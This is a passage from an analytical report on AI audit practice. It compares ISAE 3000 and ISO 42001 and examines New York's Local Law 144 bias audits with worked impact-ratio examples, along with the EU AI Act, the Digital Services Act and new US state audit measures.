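In his May 2026 post, Brown argues that people working on AI assurance keep reinventing rules that accountants settled long ago. He wants them to build on ISAE 3000, the existing international assurance standard. The byline names only Brown, though the post ends with biographies of him and Max Rizzuto, a BABL AI auditor, and Davidovic is not credited. BABL AI conducts audits under ISAE 3000 and lobbied the European Commission to base its audit rules for large online platforms on the standard, so the firm benefits if others adopt it.

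ISAE 3000 separates five roles, which one can apply to the CV-ranking tool:

| Role | Task | For the CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under examination | The vendor |
| Measurer or evaluator | Measures it against the criteria | The vendor's data scientists, or a specialist testing firm |
| Engaging party | Commissions the work | The vendor, a large customer or a regulator |
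| Practitioner | Gives the independent opinion | The audit firm |
| Intended users | Rely on the report | Employers, applicants or a regulator |

One organisation can fill several roles, but the practitioner must be independent of the responsible party. The practitioner can offer reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance ends in a positive opinion, for example that the tool meets the criteria. Limited assurance ends in a weaker statement that the practitioner has found nothing to suggest the tool fails to meet them.

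The standard also requires suitable criteria, which must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A comparison of selection rates for men and women is relevant to an employer worried about discrimination, but it is incomplete if the employer also needs to know about race. The criterion is reliable if two competent auditors would get much the same result from the same evidence. It is not neutral if someone drafted it to produce a pass, and it is not understandable if the employer cannot tell what a pass means.

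Auditors can presume that criteria from a recognised body are suitable. When they write criteria for an engagement, as AI auditors mostly do, they have to judge the suitability themselves. This allows opinion shopping, because an accommodating auditor can choose easy criteria and declare them suitable without having to distort its opinion.

ISAE 3000 also allows the vendor to be the engaging party, and so to pick its own auditor. Brown is right that the standard covers how an auditor should gather evidence, report and stay independent. But the protection the 2024 paper found in finance came from regulators and the law as well as professional standards, and adopting ISAE 3000 would not by itself provide the regulators or the laws.

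### The contrast with ISO 42001

Many companies seek certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk management and documentation. Brown considers the standard valuable and recommends it for the organisation, but he recommends ISAE 3000 for claims about a particular system. A company can have excellent paperwork and still use a hiring model that produces biased results, which an audit of its management system would not catch.

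Several people Groves and colleagues interviewed were harsher. One auditor complained that a company could meet some ISO 42001 criteria with either a tiny effort or an enormous one, and that a standard that treats the two alike is of little use. The Seville signatories, however, named ISO 42001 and related standards among those they meant to follow. Their list, which was not exhaustive, left out ISAE 3000.

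The contrast is less sharp in practice than in Brown's argument. He acknowledges that an ISAE 3000 engagement can also examine processes. In the criteria that Lam and colleagues wrote for New York's law, two of the three sections cover governance and risk assessment, and only one covers the bias figures. ISAE 3000 allows an auditor to test what a system does, but the auditor has to do so only if the criteria require it.

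### Three gaps, and systems that change their answers

Brown concedes that ISAE 3000 leaves three gaps. The largest is the shortage of suitable criteria for technical claims. Another is that the people best able to test AI systems often lack assurance training, and trained assurers often cannot test them. The last is that many AI systems give different answers to the same input, whereas a set of accounts stays the same while the auditor examines it. This difference gives rise to the most serious objection to the comparison with accounting.

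Suppose a criterion requires women's selection rate to be at least 80% of men's, and a tool built on a language model screens the same 100 men and 100 women twice. These figures are invented:

first run: 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75, a fail

second run: 34% ÷ 40% = 0.85, a pass

Results can vary between runs even when neither the candidates nor the software has changed. An auditor could ask for many runs and look at both the average and the spread, but the criterion would have to specify how many runs are enough and whether a bad one matters if the average is good. Brown admits that such questions are not yet settled. Under indirect verification, a vendor that does its own testing could also repeat the test until it passed and submit only that run, so the auditor would need a record of every run.

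Running a test more times does not solve every problem. As Groves and colleagues point out, a change of spelling in a prompt can produce a notably different answer, and a test result may not hold after an update. But auditors are used to giving opinions on uncertain figures, since accounts include estimates such as how many loans will go unpaid. The objection therefore does not rule out ISAE 3000, but an honest opinion would cover a named version of the system, tested on stated inputs over a stated number of runs, and would go out of date much faster than an opinion on last year's accounts.

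### Public oversight and a more plural profession

Critics of a purely private market want public bodies to play a larger part. Most of the experts in Groves and colleagues' study agreed that governments or national accreditation schemes should support certification. The researchers warn that without a trusted public body, groups with other interests could capture the profession. One interviewee proposed that the UK Accreditation Service, which already accredits medical laboratories, should oversee AI assurance firms. Two wanted regulators to punish auditors who break professional rules. Accreditation could exclude the most lenient auditors, although vendors would still be able to choose among the rest.

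Public rules can also limit who is able to audit. Another interviewee feared that the EU's audit requirements for online platforms were so demanding that only the Big Four accounting firms could meet them, and thought this was largely what had happened. Brown quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's call for a profession that is "plural rather than in the hands of a few consultancies" and presents it as compatible with ISAE 3000. But the standard may make such a profession harder to achieve, because large accounting firms already have the quality-management systems and ethics procedures that go with it, while a small group of sociologists or data scientists would have to build them. Joint teams of accountants and technical experts would help, provided the accountants did not treat the experts as optional.

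ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* reports that the UK government's 2025 roadmap for AI assurance considered professional certification but suggested that a regulated body might be premature, partly because AI was changing so quickly. As an alternative, the roadmap describes certifying a procedure, such as a bias audit, instead of the person who carries it out. That would test the method more directly, though a good procedure still needs a competent and independent auditor.

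According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, a consortium that includes the UK Accreditation Service, the British Standards Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute has made the choice between certification and registration part of its programme of work. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports that a further study by the Ada Lovelace Institute found only limited evidence that current approaches to AI assurance are effective. The study also found that many organisations still rely on assessing themselves, and called for more independent scrutiny and standard ways of measuring results.

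## How audits fit into AI laws

A law can force companies to submit to an audit, which even a strict auditor cannot do. New York City was the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of hiring software that private companies use, through Local Law 144. Lam and colleagues, including Davidovic, used that law to show how an auditor can turn a legal text into audit criteria.

### New York's hiring law

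The city passed the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *AEDT FAQ*. The law applies to promotion as well as hiring. It requires employers to have the tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

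The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in other ways. A recruiter who treats a ranking as one factor among several can therefore be exempt, even if a competitor using the same software is covered.

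The audit must at least compare how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the companies that do. But the rules leave much open, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that they do not settle whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

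### Turning the law into criteria

Lam and colleagues divide their criteria for the law into three parts:

| Part | What the vendor must show | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Which tool and data it tested, what counts as a good outcome for a candidate, and the impact ratio for each group | The ratios, yes; many of the supporting explanations and tests, no |
| Governance | That a committee or person is accountable for bias risks, can influence changes to the product, and was doing this job before the audit began | No |
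| Risk assessment | That it has identified and evaluated risks of bias within the past year, covering every stage from design to use | No |

The authors acknowledge that they go beyond what the law requires in governance and risk assessment. They argue that an auditor cannot judge whether a disparate impact analysis is rigorous without knowing who controls the risk and how the vendor decided which harms to look for.

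The argument is stronger for risk assessment than for governance. Someone who has studied how recruiters use a ranking tool may realise that the vendor should count interviews rather than job offers, which can change the result. An accountable committee has no effect on the calculation and matters mainly for whether anybody acts on a bad result, which the law does not require.

Even the disparate impact part of the audit requires more than the law does. The vendor must justify its default settings, estimate the uncertainty in its ratios and test whether differences are statistically significant. A vendor could therefore fail this audit even though its customers had everything they needed to comply with the law. The vendor could also avoid the extra work by hiring an auditor who only calculated the ratios.

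### A worked example

Suppose a CV-ranking tool selects 40 of 100 applicants from one racial group and 28 of 100 from another. These figures are invented. The impact ratio compares the two selection rates:

impact ratio = 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70

The US federal agencies that enforce employment discrimination law generally regard a ratio below 0.8, such as 0.70, as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a guideline rather than a legal definition of discrimination.

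But with only 200 applicants, the gap could be partly a matter of luck. For samples of 30 or more, Lam and colleagues require a z-test, which compares the gap with the variation one would expect if the tool selected both groups at the same underlying rate. The tool selected 68 of the 200 applicants overall, or 34%:

z = (0.40 − 0.28) ÷ √(0.34 × 0.66 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.79

By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so this one isn't significant. That doesn't show the tool is fair. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.70, but z would be about 5.7, far too large to attribute to chance.

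The criteria do not set a limit for either figure. If a ratio is below 0.8, the vendor must justify why the group is at a disadvantage, and it must calculate statistical significance correctly. An auditor could pass a tool with a ratio of 0.70 if they found the justification adequate. A pass therefore means that the vendor has examined bias properly, which is less than most applicants would assume if they heard that a tool had "passed a bias audit".

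### Compliance without a pass

Lam and colleagues complain that an employer can comply with Local Law 144 even if its tool fails the audit. The employer needs only a recent audit and a published summary. It could publish a ratio of 0.70, or even 0.20, and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. They think this focus on disclosure limits what their own audit can achieve, because the law doesn't require anyone to reduce the bias that an audit finds.

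Disclosure could still work if applicants avoided employers with poor results, or used the published figures to sue. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people about the law for *Auditing Work*. Some hoped that audits would support lawsuits or action by regulators, but another thought that the burden of proof made it practically impossible for a job seeker to complain successfully.

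Requiring a pass would be an improvement, but it would create new problems. The city would have to choose a threshold, and a fixed cutoff of 0.8 would fail some small employers by chance. Vendors would also have a much stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor, because they would lose sales if they failed. A pass requirement would therefore need public criteria and supervision of auditors, both of which the 2024 paper also recommends.

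### How the law has worked

*Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. It found only 19 published audits in a city with thousands of employers, and five of those came from vendors that had no duty to publish one.

This low number does not prove that employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered and there is no central register of audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) coined the title phrase of their paper, *Null Compliance*, to describe cases where an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is exempt or breaking the law.

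The interviews also support Lam and colleagues' worries about auditors. Some employers did early audits in-house, arguing that another department counted as independent. One auditor said the rules on sampling were so loose that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick data that gave "stellar results". Vendors often held the data but had no legal duty to share it. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women.

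The interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor should also give advice. Two refused to call themselves auditors because they helped clients prepare. Another said working closely with clients on their data allowed a better audit. That is a fair argument for second-party assessment, but not for letting an adviser act as the independent auditor.

In a later, larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024, covering 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* had found that 96% of 386 individual ratios were above 0.8, but the two figures are compatible because one audit contains many ratios.

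The results were hard to interpret because the race or sex of some applicants was unknown in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change each impact ratio. Suppose that another 30 applicants in the worked example did not state their race. If all 30 belonged to the less-selected group and the tool rejected them all, that group's selection rate would be 28 ÷ 130 and the impact ratio would fall to 0.54. If the tool instead selected all 30, the ratio would rise to 1.12.

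Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios in the study could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the others. Missing demographic data can therefore make a ratio printed to two decimal places far less certain than it looks.

The required measures can also fail to show where a tool does harm. If an employer interviews only the top 10% of candidates, two groups may score above the median at equal rates but be interviewed at very unequal rates. Because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers, an employer may also rely on an audit that includes little or none of its own data.

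Gerchick and colleagues criticize some of the work of BABL AI, which produced 16% of the reports in their study. They object that one auditor, whom they do not name in the text, declared that tools had "passed" although demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The two reports they cite are BABL AI's 2023 and 2024 audits of Eightfold's matching model. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect. BABL AI's screening of prospective clients could explain that, but so could leniency. The researchers also cite the firm's 2024 HackerRank audit, which reported identical selection rates for every group, among cases that raise serious concerns about whether test data reflects real use.

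The two sides agree, though, that a verdict needs clear rules. Lam and colleagues had warned that a simple pass or fail could be hard to interpret without shared norms for using it. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to give a verdict, but under clear guidelines that they publish with the audit.

Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper reports. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the DCWP. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

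Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of these concerned the auditor's independence. Both work for DCI, which conducts audits under the law. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review could not show how many other companies should have published one but had not.

The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Applicants seldom know enough about a hiring tool to complain about it, so this refusal leaves one of the largest gaps open.

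### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act relies mainly on conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. The Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as a high-risk use. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of such software, usually the vendor, carries out a first-party assessment, which doesn't require anyone outside the company to take part. The provider checks its quality-management system and technical documentation against the Act, then signs a declaration of conformity.

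The same procedure applies to most other uses on the list, including education and credit scoring. The exception is biometrics, such as remote facial recognition. A provider of a high-risk biometric system may assess it alone only if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise, the provider must use a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess conformity. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own legislation, which usually involves a notified body.

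These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The date for the listed uses, including hiring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

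Lam and colleagues, citing the European Commission's 2021 proposal, list the AI Act among laws that offer "no guidelines on independence at all". This is wrong about the adopted Act. Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body's managers and assessors may not take part in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and the body must avoid any activity, especially consultancy, that might conflict with its independent judgement. The 2021 proposal already required basic independence from the provider, so the statement was too broad about that text as well.

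For hiring software, however, the complaint is largely justified, because rules on the independence of notified bodies do not protect applicants if the vendor never has to use one. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, likewise treat conformity assessment as mainly self-assessment. They want the Act to give researchers and civil society groups access to data and models so they can run their own audits.

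A vendor of hiring software can still buy an external audit of its compliance with the Act, and BABL AI sells these audits. An audit may reassure customers and reveal mistakes in the vendor's own assessment, but the vendor remains responsible for the declaration of conformity.

The firm's published comments on the Act mostly explain it. Werner (2023), in *Founder and CEO of BABL AI Gives Talk at Ashoka AI Lab*, reports that Brown explained the Act's main compliance requirements, but does not say what he thought of them. In his May 2026 post, which discusses conformity assessment in general, Brown considers the technical standards now in development necessary but expects them to take time. He also argues that fixed procedures alone will not suit systems whose behaviour varies with context, and that the more flexible ISAE 3000 should supplement them.

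### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to the kind of auditing proposed in the 2024 paper. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. In the 12 months before the audit, the auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters being audited, and it must agree not to do so for 12 months afterwards. This is a limited version of the ban on cross-selling that Lam and colleagues list among possible safeguards. The auditor gives one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform must publish the report, though it may remove confidential information.

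Platforms still choose their auditors. Hartmann and colleagues cite the worry that large companies could use their market power to influence them.

Brown sees these audits as proof that existing assurance standards can work for algorithms. He writes that the European Commission explicitly used ISAE 3000 as a benchmark for its audit method, required reasonable assurance, and referred to an accounting standard on quality management in audit firms.

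The Commission's detailed audit rules, a delegated regulation of 2023, clearly borrow from accounting. According to Lam and colleagues, auditors must analyse three kinds of risk before choosing their methods. For a platform's duty to remove illegal content, these are the risk that the platform breaches the duty (inherent risk), that its internal checks miss the breach (control risk), and that the auditor misses it too (detection risk). Financial auditors use the same three categories. This supports Brown's general point, but much of auditing uses these categories, so they do not by themselves show that the Commission relied on ISAE 3000. Brown also says BABL AI's lobbying helped push the Commission towards the standard, but the only evidence for that is his own account.

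His criticism of the audits is more informative because it works against his case. He writes that most of the requirements concerned procedures, such as whether a platform had a risk-management process and followed its own policies. The large accounting firms could handle these. But criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved were largely missing, so each audit firm had to develop its own from the text of the law.

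Brown concludes that the assurance framework was sound and only lacked suitable criteria. That may overrate the framework, because if each audit firm writes its own tests, a platform can choose the firm with the easiest ones.

### New measures in the United States

Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of the largest developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law of its kind. The law meets the 2024 paper's condition that auditors be independent. For the audits to be comparable, developers and auditors will also need to agree on shared criteria by 2028.

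Under a voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in December. That deadline falls a month before minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due. An outside auditor whom the company pays is not independent in the paper's sense unless there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest.

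Virginia has so far only ordered a study. In April 2026 its legislature told a state commission to examine whether "independent verification organizations" could assess AI models and applications, and to report by 1 November. The study does not meet any of the paper's conditions, but it addresses the shortage of criteria, because the commission must consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist and how well current methods can show that safeguards work. Brown thinks ISAE 3000 already provides the structure for answering such questions and urges the state to start from it.
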